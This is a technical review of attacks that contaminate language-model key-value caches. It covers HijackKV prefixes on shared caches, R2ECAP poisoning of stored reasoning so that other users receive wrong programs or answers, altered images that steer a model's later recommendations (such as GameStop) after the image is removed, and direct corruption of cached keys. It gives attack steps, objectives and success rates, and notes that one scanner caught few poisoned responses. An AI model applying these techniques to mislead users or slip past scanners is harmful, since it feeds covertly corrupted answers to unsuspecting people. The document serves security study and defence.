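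Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B to a gap in capability. They draw on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that models come to represent the world in similar ways as they become more capable. A prefix optimised on one capable model should then also work on another, but not on a much weaker one. Llama-3.2-3B doesn't fit this explanation, because it is slightly less accurate than Qwen3-4B yet has the highest targeted rate in the table. Being in the same model family might help, but Llama-3.2-1B is in that family too and has one of the lowest rates. With six models, it is hard to tell what determines transfer.

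The tests didn't include any model with private weights. An attack could in principle transfer to such a model, but these figures give no basis for estimating how often that would happen.

### What has to be true of the service

The success rates above apply once the victim's request has received the contaminated cache. In practice, several things have to happen before that.

The attack works only if the operator has turned on position-independent reuse. LMCache, a widely known package for storing and sharing KV caches, includes CacheBlend, but according to LMCache's *Overview* the operator has to select it when starting the server. Operators have good reason to select it, because it can shorten the wait for the first token. *Accelerating OpenClaw Agents with CacheBlend* (Chen, 2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, was given two successive questions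 about the same document. On the second question, exact-prefix reuse covered 48% of the prompt and the first token took 4.1 seconds, while CacheBlend covered 98% and took 2.3 seconds. The demonstration put the question before the document, which is the worst case for exact-prefix reuse, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

Users must also share a cache. LMCache lets several vLLM instances on the same machine use a common store. The AI tools company Weights & Biases says that requests with identical prefixes may by default reuse a cache on shared infrastructure. HijackKV cannot exploit this exact-prefix reuse, so a service with a shared cache is not necessarily vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues don't identify a public service that combines sharing between users with position-independent reuse. They ran all their experiments offline, and before publication they informed the founders of a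 startup that sells position-independent caching.

vLLM's *Prefix caching* describes a salt that separates users. vLLM adds it only to the first block, and the chain of hashes carries it to the rest. A position-independent cache has no such chain, so it would have to add the salt to every chunk.

The attack is also blocked if a normal request has already cached a harmless version of the passage, because the server will reuse that version for the attacker's request instead of storing a new one. Popular passages are the most useful to an attacker because many victims will send them, but this also makes them the most likely to be cached already. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack suits moderately popular material, such as shared documents, code files and agent skill files. In their main experiments, they assumed that the passage was not already cached. In a preliminary test, they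 could tell whether a passage was cached with 81% accuracy from a single query.

The contaminated entry then has to stay in the store until a victim uses it. When a store is full, the server deletes entries according to a fixed rule. Yao and colleagues delete the least recently used entry, and LMCache offers the same rule among others. This rule makes a frequently used passage hard for an attacker to replace, but it would also protect a contaminated entry, since each use by a victim makes the entry recent again. Deleting the oldest entry regardless of use would remove the contaminated one sooner, but it would also remove harmless entries and so give the attacker new opportunities. LMCache can copy entries from memory to persistent storage, where they may last longer.

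Finally, a victim has to ask roughly the question the attacker prepared the prefix for. This condition seems easy to meet when the shared text is a returns policy and much harder when it is a long technical manual. Nobody has yet measured how often all these conditions occur together. Zhang and colleagues suggest replaying records of realistic traffic under different deletion rules, which would show how often a contaminated entry reaches anyone.

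### Why independently encoded chunks are less exposed

The attack works only if the server stores a passage's states from a request in which the attacker's text came before the passage. Many retrieval systems instead store plain caches, which they compute before any user asks a question. An attacker could influence a plain cache only by changing the passage's text, and the change would be visible in the victim's prompt.

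Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, which matters because much of the research on position-independent reuse assumes this design. *DARIC* (2026), another proposal for selective recomputation, describes existing systems as generating each chunk's cache independently in advance, and *CacheWeave* describes position-independent caching in much the same terms. The HijackKV paper's general conclusion that position-independent caches are "inherently insecure" is therefore too broad. The danger comes from reusing conditioned caches, and a system can reuse chunks in any position without storing them in conditioned form.

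Real systems can depart from the pure design, however. Yao and colleagues compute most chunks in advance but also save chunks that the engine first processes during a live request. A single chunk missing from the store could then give an attacker an opening, even if the stored chunks are safe.

LMCache's documentation has examples of both approaches. The code in *KV blending* sends each chunk to the model alone before combining the chunks in a prompt. The example in *Blending*, which documents a mode that the project has since deprecated, instead sends one prompt with a system instruction followed by three chunks, stores the chunks separately, and reuses them in a different order. With normal attention, the second chunk's states in that first prompt would depend on the instruction and the first chunk. In the current version, when the operator has turned CacheBlend on, ordinary store operations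 also register chunk fingerprints for later reuse. This suggests that CacheBlend can reuse states from live requests too, though the documentation doesn't discuss what text those states depend on.

The order of the prompt also affects whether an attacker can put a prefix before the passage. If an application always puts retrieved documents before the user's question, an attacker who can write only the question cannot affect the documents' states. Agents often use a different order. In the OpenClaw prompts that Chen describes, the conversation history comes before the retrieved documents, so anything a user wrote in an earlier turn can influence the states of a document retrieved later. If the server stores those states and shares them with other users, an attacker could use an ordinary conversation to place the prefix that HijackKV needs.

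## Discarded reasoning that survives in a reused cache

Many retrieval systems avoid conditioned caches, but some newer systems for AI agents store them on purpose. The text before the stored part is the model's own reasoning about an earlier problem, and the designers want that reasoning to influence later answers.

### Why a system would keep states instead of text

*Log-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works on a question in rounds. In each round, the model either answers or asks a follow-up question. Afterwards, the system runs the model over its responses from all rounds but stores only the keys and values of the last response. When the agent works on a new task, the system finds the three stored responses closest in meaning to the agent's current question and places their caches before the prompt.

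Chen and colleagues considered storing text instead of a cache. The full text of all rounds is long and contains a lot of irrelevant material, while the last response alone omits the reasoning behind it. A conditioned cache of the last response uses no more memory than a plain one, but its states also depend on the earlier rounds.

They tested these options with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents (Musique and 2WikiMultiHop) and two sets of multiple-choice questions in maths and science (GPQA and MMLU-Pro). They used 70% of the questions to fill the store and the rest for testing. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

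| What the agent retrieves | Musique | 2WikiMultiHop | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0 | 51.6 | 18.5 | 41.3 |
| Text of all rounds | 27.8 | 56.9 | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| Text of the last response | 30.7 | 55.0 | 18.5 | 42.0 |
| Plain cache of the last response | 28.7 | 48.3 | 19.3 | 40.7 |
| Conditioned cache of the last response | 32.2 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 42.3 |

The conditioned cache scored 2 to 11 points higher than the plain cache on all four sets. Both caches store the same words and differ only in the influence of the discarded reasoning, so this is a harmless case of the effect that an attacker would exploit.

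The advantage over ordinary text is less convincing. Outside GPQA, the conditioned cache beat the text of the last response by at most 1.5 points. The 12-point gain on GPQA was measured on about 134 questions. On the questions used to fill the store, where one would expect a larger gain, the gain was only 3 points. Without the store, the agent scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's four options. It had only three rounds to answer, and unanswered questions counted as wrong, so some of the gain may come from the agent reaching an answer in time.

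Storing states also takes a lot of space. The stores took up 27 to 46 GB, although keeping only the states of each final answer or follow-up question reduced this to about 6 GB on average.

Chen and colleagues left wrong reasoning in the store because an operator usually doesn't know the correct answers. In a longer test on Musique, the stored reasoning corrected 64 wrong answers but also turned 56 of 220 correct answers into wrong ones. Retrieved reasoning may therefore mislead the model fairly often even without an attacker.

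Other agent designs also reuse states outside their original context. *AgentKVShift* (2026) deals with memories that an agent encodes once, when it first observes them, and later retrieves for a different question. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) lets an agent manage its own active cache and reuse the parts it keeps without recomputing them. As in cache compaction, the kept states can still reflect passages the agent dropped.

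### From a misleading trace to a stored response

R2ECAP, short for Reused Reasoning-Cache Poisoning, is an attack by Zhu and colleagues on systems of this kind. In the design of Chen and colleagues, the store is filled in advance and does not change during use. Zhu and colleagues add one feature to this design, which lets users save responses they are satisfied with to a store that all users share. The attacker knows roughly how the system works but has only the chat interface.

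In one test, programs should sort items in ascending order, but the attacker wants other users to receive programs that sort them in descending order.

1. The attacker leads the model to reason about a slightly changed version of the task, in which descending order is correct.
2. The model then writes a response that refers back to this reasoning without repeating it, and gives a program that sorts in descending order.
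3. The attacker saves the response. The system discards the reasoning along with its keys and values, and stores the conditioned cache of the response.
4. Another user asks for a program that sorts in ascending order. The system retrieves the stored response and places its cache before the prompt, and the model writes a program that sorts in descending order.

The reasoning in step 1 is the transient input, and the saved response is the carrier text. Unlike the shared passage in HijackKV, the saved response contains the wrong answer, and anyone who compared the program with the task could see the mistake.

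The attacker cannot insert these texts directly and has to get the model to write them. Zhu and colleagues tested a search that starts from the desired final pair of texts and works back to an opening prompt. Within 20 calls to the model, this backward search found a satisfactory pair in 91% of 90 trials. Two searches that started from the opening prompt succeeded in 26% and 54%. When the conversation needed one more round, the backward search succeeded in 27% of trials and the others in 2%.

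Another language model, DeepSeek-V4, judged whether a pair was satisfactory, so these trials measure the quality of the texts, not their effect on a victim. For the success rates below, Zhu and colleagues ran a prefill over pairs they had already prepared. They don't report testing the whole attack, from the attacker's first message to the victim's answer.

### Exact questions and related questions

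The tests used three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. All the figures are targeted success rates, which count an attack only if it produced the result the attacker chose. On GPQA, that result was the option after the correct one, so B if the answer was A. On the two programming datasets, MBPP and BigCodeBench, it was a specific change in the program's behaviour, such as adding numbers instead of multiplying them, or treating every file as if it existed. The program also had to run.

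In the first setting, the attacker knows the victim's exact question and the system always loads the poisoned cache. In the second, the attacker knows only the topic. Zhu and colleagues filled the store with responses to some tasks from each group, then tested the models on other tasks from the same group. The system retrieved the three closest entries. The simple attack in the table also begins with misleading reasoning but leaves the saved response to chance.

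| Model | Dataset | Simple attack, exact question | HijackKV, exact question | R2ECAP, exact question | R2ECAP, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GPQA | 13% | 2% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MBPP | 2% | 42% | 57% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BigCodeBench | 7% | 18% | 61% | 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | GPQA | 29% | 68% | 79% | 22% |
| GLM-4-9B | MBPP | 0% | 16% | 71% | 46% |
| GLM-4-9B | BigCodeBench | 0% | 19% | 77% | 16% |
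| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 26% | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | 1% | 49% | 40% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BigCodeBench | 12% | 37% | 67% | 22% |

R2ECAP succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases when the attacker knew the exact question, and in 16% to 46% when the attacker knew only the topic. The simple attack almost never worked on the programming tasks, so misleading reasoning has little effect unless the saved response also contains the wrong answer.

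Zhu and colleagues attribute the good results on related MBPP tasks to the target behaviour shared by all tasks in a group. That can't be the whole explanation, because tasks within each BigCodeBench group also share a target behaviour, and there the rates fell by more than half. BigCodeBench tasks are more complicated and use many software libraries, which may make it harder for a stored program to influence the next one.

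Questions in a GPQA group have much less in common, sometimes only a word such as "quantum" or "stars". To succeed, the model would have to infer from stored answers to unrelated questions that the rule is to choose the next option.

The test with related questions also favours the attacker. Zhu and colleagues describe a store filled from their poisoned examples and mention no harmless entries, so the three retrieved caches were probably all poisoned. In a store with thousands of harmless responses, a poisoned entry would have to rank among the three closest to be retrieved, and the other two might counteract it. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often users of a busy service would receive a wrong answer.

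### How much of the effect is hidden

A success rate of 73% doesn't mean that the missing reasoning changed 73% of the answers. The model might also have copied the wrong answer from the saved response. Zhu and colleagues separate the two influences by comparing the conditioned and plain caches of the response, R₂. The residual is the difference between them:

$$\Delta_{R_2}=C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2}-C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$$

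Before subtracting, they adjust both caches to the same position in the prompt, so that the residual Δ doesn't merely reflect that R₂ originally came later. *AgentKVShift* instead uses "residual" to mean the difference between a stored cache and the one the model would compute in the current prompt. Even a plain cache can have a residual in that sense.

They then measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer with no cache, with the plain cache and with the conditioned cache. The change from no cache to the plain cache shows the effect of the visible response, and the further change from the plain cache to the conditioned cache shows what the missing reasoning adds.

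The conditioned cache had a higher success rate than the plain one in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was largest on the programming tasks. But the rates in the table overstate how much the hidden part of the attack contributed wherever the plain cache alone could mislead the model.

On GPQA, the models sometimes chose the attacker's option even without a cache. A model guessing at random among four options would choose it 25% of the time. The rates of 73% and 79% with the exact question are far above this, but the rates of 20% to 24% with related questions are no clear evidence that the attack worked. The simple attack's 13% to 29% on GPQA may also be mostly chance. Chance hardly affects the results on the programming tasks, because a model is unlikely to produce the specified fault by accident.

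Zhu and colleagues compared the three conditions only for exact questions. For related questions, a plain cache of the same responses might work almost as well, since a model given three programs with the same odd behaviour could imitate them. The size of the hidden effect is therefore unknown for related questions, which are the more realistic setting.

The comparison also lacks a conditioned cache computed after harmless reasoning. The saved response refers back to earlier reasoning, which is missing when the model computes the plain cache. Perhaps a response has more influence when it follows any coherent reasoning than when it stands alone. Chen and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, since conditioned caches also did better in their system, where nobody was trying to mislead the model.

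A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B partly fills this gap. Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of reasoning traces that differed only in one value, each followed by a passage that didn't state it. They added the difference between the two caches to the model's states for that passage and measured which value the model preferred when answering a question. In 83 of 96 comparisons, the preference shifted towards the value in the missing trace. Differences in style or length can't explain the shift, because the traces in each pair were otherwise identical.

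The average shift was modest. It would raise the probability of one value from 42% to 58% in a model otherwise undecided between the two. The median shift would raise it from 46% to 54%. The effect was strongest for questions about whether one statement follows from another and very small for arithmetic. The 96 comparisons reuse 24 scenarios in four prompt formats, so they provide less independent evidence than 96 separate scenarios would.

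This is the only test of R2ECAP's mechanism in which the carrier text doesn't contain the attacker's answer, so it is the closest to an attack with a fully clean prompt. But it measured which of two given values the model preferred, not what the model would have written. It shows that discarded reasoning can push a model in a particular direction, but not that the push is strong enough to change many answers by itself.

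In the main attack, the wrong answer is visible in the saved response, but the text-boundary scanner that Zhu and colleagues tried flagged only 1% of the responses. A program that sorts in the wrong direction doesn't look like an attack, and a scanner would need the original task to detect the mistake.

### Comparing R2ECAP with HijackKV

HijackKV's rates ranged from 2% to 68% and were lower than R2ECAP's in every combination except MBPP with Qwen2.5-7B. Across the nine combinations, HijackKV averaged 29% and R2ECAP averaged 63%. In the targeted attacks of Zhang and colleagues, however, HijackKV averaged 90%.

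Much of the difference between 90% and 29% may come from the tasks. The original question-answering tests required only a few words from the model, while an attack on MBPP or BigCodeBench succeeded only if the model wrote a complete program with one specific fault. HijackKV's earlier success on code was on an easier task, making a program begin with nonsense. The tests also used different models.

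Zhu and colleagues also gave HijackKV a smaller search budget, with the same prefix length but about a fifth fewer optimisation steps and, as far as the two descriptions can be compared, fewer candidates at each step. Zhang and colleagues found that success rises quickly over the first steps and then levels off, so the missing steps probably explain only a small part of the difference. The smaller number of candidates may matter more.

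It is also unclear whether the HijackKV cache contained the same trace and response as the R2ECAP cache. Zhu and colleagues write that they placed the optimised tokens between the first trace and the retained response. If both texts were the same as in R2ECAP, adding tokens optimised for the attacker's answer reduced the success rate on GPQA with Gemma-2-9B from 73% to 2%, which would suggest that the optimisation had gone wrong. If they were different, R2ECAP may have had the advantage of a retained response that stated the wrong answer. Either way, the comparison doesn't show which method of contaminating a cache is stronger.

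R2ECAP's practical advantages are easier to establish. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, and Zhu and colleagues report that preparing an example took about 10 seconds, compared with 800 for HijackKV. They also used the same pairs of texts on all three models, so the rates in the table don't depend on adapting the attack to each one. HijackKV prefixes optimised on GLM-4-9B did worse on the other models than prefixes made for those models. On MBPP, the rate fell from 42% to 24% with Gemma-2-9B and from 49% to 29% with Qwen2.5-7B.

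Zhu and colleagues suggest that R2ECAP carries over better because it uses natural language. But readable prefixes did poorly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the carrier text contained the correct answer. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that a good part of R2ECAP's success comes from the wrong answer in the saved response. Running both attacks with the same carrier text, with and without the attacker's answer, would show how large that part is.

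## Images and learned inputs that act after removal

The victim brings an altered image into their own conversation, so the attack doesn't need the shared store through which HijackKV and R2ECAP reach other users. The session keeps the states of the text that followed the image and can still use them after the system removes the image.

### An image that stays in the conversation

The original form of the attack works while the image is still in the context. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes a person who finds a picture of a landmark online and asks a model where the landmark is. The model answers correctly, and the conversation moves on to other subjects. Much later, the person asks which stock to buy, and the model recommends GameStop. An uploaded image usually stays in the context for the whole conversation, so the model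 can still attend to it when it answers this trigger question.

The attacker may change each colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice. An algorithm adjusts the pixels over 2,000 steps to make the model answer the opening question about the image normally and give the attacker's answer to the trigger question. Throughout, it varies the number of unrelated turns between the two questions so that the result doesn't depend on one particular conversation. Images made without the goal of a normal opening answer and without the unrelated turns almost never worked beyond the opening turn.

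Schlarmann and Hein tried four targets (a stock, a political party, a phone and a nonexistent car, the "Apple iCar") on three open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target answer and had not mentioned the target in any earlier reply. Some images worked for every combination of model and target, including in conversations of more than 10,000 tokens. The models sometimes invented reasons for their advice, such as the iCar's safety features.

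The success rate fell to 0% when Dobre and colleagues masked such images. The model still answered the unrelated questions normally, and it declined to give the recommendation. The altered image must have left the states of the earlier turns slightly different from how an unaltered one would have left them, but the difference didn't produce the attacker's answer.

### Optimising for the effect after removal

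The tokens of the trigger question can attend to the image directly while it is visible. After the image is masked, it can affect the answer only through the turns between the image and the question, whose tokens attended to it earlier.

In the two-layer example, this indirect path is much weaker. Let A be the image, with a value *a* that the attacker chooses, B the conversation and C the trigger question. If A stays visible, C's final value is about 5.4 + 1.28*a*. If A is removed after the model has processed B, C's final value is 7.5 + 0.25*a*, so the attacker has only about a fifth as much control.

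In this small model, both paths push C in the same direction, but in a real model, the change that works best through the direct path may do nothing useful through the indirect one. Optimizing with the image always in place doesn't favor changes that work through both paths, which is probably why the original images fail so completely after masking.

Persistent Visual Memory Injection gives the algorithm that reason. Dobre and colleagues keep the two goals but score the second one after removing the image:

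$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})=-\log P(y_a\mid \tilde{x},t_a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log P\big(y_\star\mid c,\,t_\star;\,KV(\tilde{x},c)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image, $t_a$ and $y_a$ are the opening question and its normal answer, and $t_\star$ and $y_\star$ are the trigger question and the attacker's answer. The second term averages over many unrelated conversations $c$. In this term, the model can no longer attend to the image, but it still uses the keys and values $KV(\tilde{x},c)$ that it computed for the conversation while the image was visible. A lower loss means that both answers are more likely.

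The pixels affect the second term only through those keys and values, so the algorithm can improve that term only by changing them. It first runs the conversation with the image visible and keeps the resulting cache, then continues from that cache with the image masked. It then works backwards from the probability of the attacker's answer through the cached states to find how each pixel should change.

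### Soft prompts as a test of possibility

Before turning to images, Dobre and colleagues tried the method on soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that replace the ones a model would look up for ordinary tokens. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used soft prompts to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can also overcome the safety training of open-weight models, faster than attacks that search for words.

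To test persistence, Dobre and colleagues took three short, harmless passages, such as a notice about a library's seed exchange, and shifted each number in the passages' token vectors by at most 0.005. Three passages, two targets and three random starting points gave 18 soft prompts for the text model Qwen3-8B. Although the passages were masked at the trigger question, altered passages still produced the attacker's answer after several unrelated turns.

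This is evidence that the effect can exist, but weak evidence of how often the attack works. The researchers tested all 18 prompts with the same sequence of unrelated questions, which they had also looked at during development, and they present the result as an illustration. The attack also visibly damaged some replies. For four of the prompts, the judge, another language model, gave a score of zero to at least one reply to an unrelated question.

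Soft prompts are impractical for attacking someone else's conversation. A service that accepts text looks up its own vector for each token, and the altered vectors don't correspond to any token, so an attacker cannot put them in a web page or an email. Anyone able to insert them would already control the software that runs the model.

Images avoid this difficulty because a pixel's colour is a number that the attacker can change slightly. The altered picture is an ordinary file that anybody can download and upload.

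### Four ways to remove the image

Dobre and colleagues tested four removal settings, which differ in when the model loses access to the image and how much of the conversation remains. In each setting, the remaining text keeps the states computed before the removal.

| Removal setting | Until when the model can attend to the image | What it can still attend to at the trigger question |
|---|---|---|
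| Late masking | Until the trigger question | All the text |
| Early masking | Until it has answered the opening question | All the text |
| Late masking with compaction | Until it has written a summary of the conversation | The system's instructions, the summary and later turns |
| Early masking with compaction | Until it has answered the opening question | The system's instructions, the summary and later turns |

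Under early masking, the only carrier text that attends to the image is the opening question and an answer such as "This is Belogradchik Fortress in Bulgaria." The image can influence later turns only through the states of these few tokens.

Early masking with compaction removes even that text before the trigger question, so no token that attended to the image is still available when the model writes the final answer. The image can still influence that answer indirectly, because it can affect the opening answer's states, which can affect the states of the following turns and the summary.

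Masking the image in these tests has the same effect as deleting its entries from the cache, as long as the remaining tokens keep their positions. Some real systems drop image tokens this way to save memory.

### Success when only the image goes

The main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B and 40 images. The attack succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases for the stock and the political party, and in about 40% to 60% for the car and the phone. These ranges cover both late and early masking, with images optimised separately for each. The unrelated questions in the tests were not among those used to make the images. The success rates fall as the conversation gets longer.

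These are targeted success rates that also require the target to be absent from earlier replies. Almost none of these successes are due to chance, because the model never gave the attacker's answer when it could not attend to the image at any point, and it gave that answer with unaltered images in only one of the combinations tested.

The difference between targets is harder to interpret because the images and opening questions also differed. The tests with the stock and the party all used pictures of landmarks and asked the model to name the landmark, while those with the car and the phone all used everyday photographs from a public collection called COCO and asked for a caption. The attack may work better with landmark pictures, or cars and phones may be harder targets. Schlarmann and Hein used the same pairings, so their results don't settle the matter either. A simple test would be to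 try the phone target on landmark pictures.

The compaction tests and a replication on a second model, Gemma-4-12B, used only landmarks paired with the stock and the party, the combinations on which the attack had already worked best.

An attack that spoils the rest of the conversation would be easy to notice, so Dobre and colleagues had a language model score each unrelated reply from 0 to 1 against the reply the victim model gave without the attack. The basic version of the attack scored poorly on some targets. A second version also trained the image to keep unrelated replies close to normal and to work with differently worded trigger questions. With late masking, the second version raised the average quality for the phone target from 0.46 to 0.92 and hardly affected the attack's success.

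With early masking, the second version reduced success from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone, without consistently improving quality. The image can influence everything that follows only through one short exchange, which may not be enough to achieve the extra goals as well. The second version added two goals at once, so it's unclear from these results which one caused the drop.

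### Compaction that keeps the summary's cache

In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) keep the states that the model computed while writing the summary, when it could still attend to the old conversation, so it doesn't have to process the summary again after compaction. They do this to save time, and their method made training between 1.2 and 11.3 times faster in tests on text-based games.

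Keeping the states can also preserve useful information. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then drop the block. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 66.1% of a set of competition maths problems when it kept the summaries' original states, and 50.8% when the system recomputed those states from the same summary text. Some of the loss may have come from the change in procedure, since the model had been trained with the original states. The set also contained only 30 problems.

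Kontonis and colleagues also showed that a summary's states can hold information missing from its text. They hid a random five-digit passcode in one block of reasoning and trained a small network to predict its digits from the states of later summaries. The network got about 65% to 71% of the digits right from the summary of that block, whose text didn't mention the passcode. It still got 23% to 27% right from the next summary, which the model computed after the block was removed. Accuracy was 10% for a summary from before the passcode appeared, the same as guessing. Information can therefore pass from one set of states to another after its source is removed, as the attack under early masking requires.

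Penaloza and colleagues found something similar with a model they had trained to use retained states to recall a removed fact. The model was told the name of a fruit, did an unrelated task with numbers, and then had to name the fruit after the system had removed the original message. It always succeeded when the system retained enough tokens. The image attack, by contrast, changes only the image and leaves the model's weights fixed.

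For the compaction tests, Dobre and colleagues had the model hold one to four unrelated exchanges after the opening turn and then write a summary. Up to four more exchanges followed before the trigger question, and the model wrote every reply itself. An attack counted as a failure if the summary or an earlier reply named the target, so it could not succeed by copying the recommendation into the summary.

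| Result | Late masking with compaction | Early masking with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Success, best of three versions at each conversation length | 89% | 70% |
| Success, one version chosen for each image | 85% | 68% |
| Success in an otherwise sound conversation | 64.4% | 56.8% |

The selection method for the top row favors the attack. Dobre and colleagues made three versions of each image from different random starting points. For each conversation length, they counted only the version that did best on the same conversations used for the reported result. An attacker can prepare several versions and choose among them, but cannot know how long the victim will talk before asking the trigger question. The middle row is therefore more realistic, although it also relies on a choice made after seeing the results.

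The average version might do much worse than the best one. In a separate test with 100-turn conversations, the best of three versions succeeded on 85% of the images, while the average over all versions was 42%. That test involved no compaction, so the gap could be different with compaction.

The bottom row uses a stricter measure, which requires that the attack succeeds, the recommendation is coherent, the summary is fully coherent, and no unrelated reply scores zero. This removes about a quarter of the successes with late masking and a fifth with early masking. In one removed case, the summary repeated "the photograph of the" until it reached the length limit, yet the model went on to recommend GameStop. A user who saw that summary would know something was wrong.

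The joint measure may be a little too strict, because the judge marked some short summaries as incoherent just for repeating a sentence. There was no matching set of conversations with unaltered images, so some of the faulty summaries may have had nothing to do with the attack. But the joint measure also uses the same best-of-three selection as the top row, which makes it more lenient. I read it as evidence that the attack can often survive this kind of compaction without obvious damage, not as an estimate of how often a single image would.

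### Changing the states while keeping the text

An altered image could also slightly change the wording of the model's earlier replies, and that wording might make the model more likely to recommend GameStop later. Dobre and colleagues tested this by swapping parts of the cache while keeping the text the same.

1. They let the model hold a conversation with the altered image in place.
2. They ran the same text through the model again, this time with the original image. This gave two caches for identical words, which differed only because of the changed pixels.
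3. They divided each cache into the states of the opening turn and the states of the later, unrelated turns.
4. They combined parts from the two caches, masked the image and asked the trigger question.

The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer. It includes only conversations in which the normal attack had worked, so the top row is 100% by construction.

| States of the opening turn | States of the later turns | Image made for late masking | Image made for early masking |
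|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered image | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Original image | 7% | 76% |
| Original image | Altered image | 20% | 0% |
| Original image | Original image | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row rules out the explanation based on wording. The text was identical to that of a successful attack, but the attack never worked when the states were computed from the original image.

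The middle rows show where the influence is stored. An image made for early masking mainly affects the opening turn, whose states are enough to produce the attacker's answer in 76% of cases. The states of the later turns are not enough by themselves. For an image made for late masking, neither set of states has much effect alone, so the influence seems to be spread over the whole conversation. This fits how the images were made, since only late masking lets the later turns attend to the image.

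Dobre and colleagues also did the reverse, by computing the model's states with the altered image for a conversation it had held with the original. The attack worked in 57% of cases with images made for late masking and 92% with those made for early masking. Since the conversation's text was produced without any attack, the altered states were enough to produce the attacker's answer.

The researchers selected cases in which the attack worked with the attacked conversation's wording, and success rates usually fall when something changes after such a selection. The drop from 100% to 57% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the wording helped the attack.

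This is better evidence for hidden influence than the cache comparison for R2ECAP, because here the text doesn't contain the attacker's answer and the same text with ordinary states has no effect. The experiment covers only the two settings without compaction, but a similar explanation is likely for the other two because a rule forbids naming the target in the summary.

### What the attack still requires

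The attacker needs the model's weights, so all tests of the persistent attack used open-weight models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Dobre and colleagues didn't test whether an image made for one model works on another.

Related attacks give some reason to expect transfer to fine-tuned models. Schlarmann and Hein used Qwen3-VL to make attack images, then tested them on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. The success rates were close to those on the original. A company that builds a private product on a public model could therefore be vulnerable. But the image stayed visible to the model in those tests, and an effect that depends on fine details of the stored states may survive fine-tuning less well.

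Altered images can also affect closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The attack tries to make a model treat one image as another. This is much simpler than the persistent attack, which must keep the conversation normal and then produce a chosen answer after the image is removed, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the persistent attack would work.

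The attack also requires the system to keep the states computed while the image was visible. Dobre and colleagues didn't test compaction in which the model processes the summary afresh. Their swap experiment suggests the attack would fail in that case, because the conversation's text had no effect without the altered states.

Defences that examine the image itself may miss persistent attacks. *AVERT* (K., 2026) reduces the success of ordinary image attacks from 86–90% to at most 0.6% by removing suspicious image features, but it removes them only when the model's current answer depends on them. The first answer in a persistent attack is normal, so such a check might leave the image unchanged at the only point when it affects the states that the system keeps.

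## Direct changes to the cache during generation

In the attacks described so far, the model computes the altered states itself. An attacker who can change the server's memory or its serving software can alter the stored numbers directly.

### Changing a key or a value

Changing a token's key alters its attention weight, and changing its value alters what the token contributes to the output. Suppose the cache holds two tokens and every vector is a single number. Token 1 has the key 2 and the value 10, token 2 has the key 0 and the value 0, and the newest token's query is 1. The attention formula gives token 1 a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, so the output is 8.8.

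| Change to token 1 | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.8 |
| Key from 2 to −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Key from 2 to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Value from 10 to −10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −8.8 |

If the attacker changes only the keys, the output stays between 0 and 10 because it is a weighted average of the two stored values. Changing a value can push the output outside that range. The effect depends on the token's weight, so changing the value of a token that the model hardly attends to does little unless the change is very large.

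### Noise, zeroing and rotation of keys

*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change cached keys while the model is running, but not its weights or the prompt. The attack, Malicious Token Injection, adds random noise to the keys, sets them to zero, or rotates them, which changes a key's direction but not its length. A token whose key is set to zero still receives attention, as the third row of the table shows, although the paper describes zeroing as removing the key. A token whose score was negative would receive more attention than before.

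They also derive a limit on how much damage a corruption of a given size can do. If the attacker adds a vector δ to a key *k*, the attention score changes by

$$\left|\frac{q\cdot(k+\delta)}{\sqrt{d}}-\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right|=\frac{|q\cdot\delta|}{\sqrt{d}}\le\frac{\|q\|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The score therefore changes by at most the length of the query times the size of the corruption, divided by √*d*. In the example, moving the key from 2 to −2 is a corruption of size 4 and lowers the score by 4, which is the maximum.

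From this, Hossain and colleagues conclude that the model's logits, the scores from which it chooses the next token, change by at most ε‖*q*‖, where ε is the size of the corruption. That doesn't follow, because the derivation covers only the attention scores in one layer. The stored values and all the later layers lie between those scores and the logits, and they can enlarge a difference. The paper's appendix assumes that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, never enlarges a difference, but it can, because it divides by the spread of the vector's numbers, which may be small.

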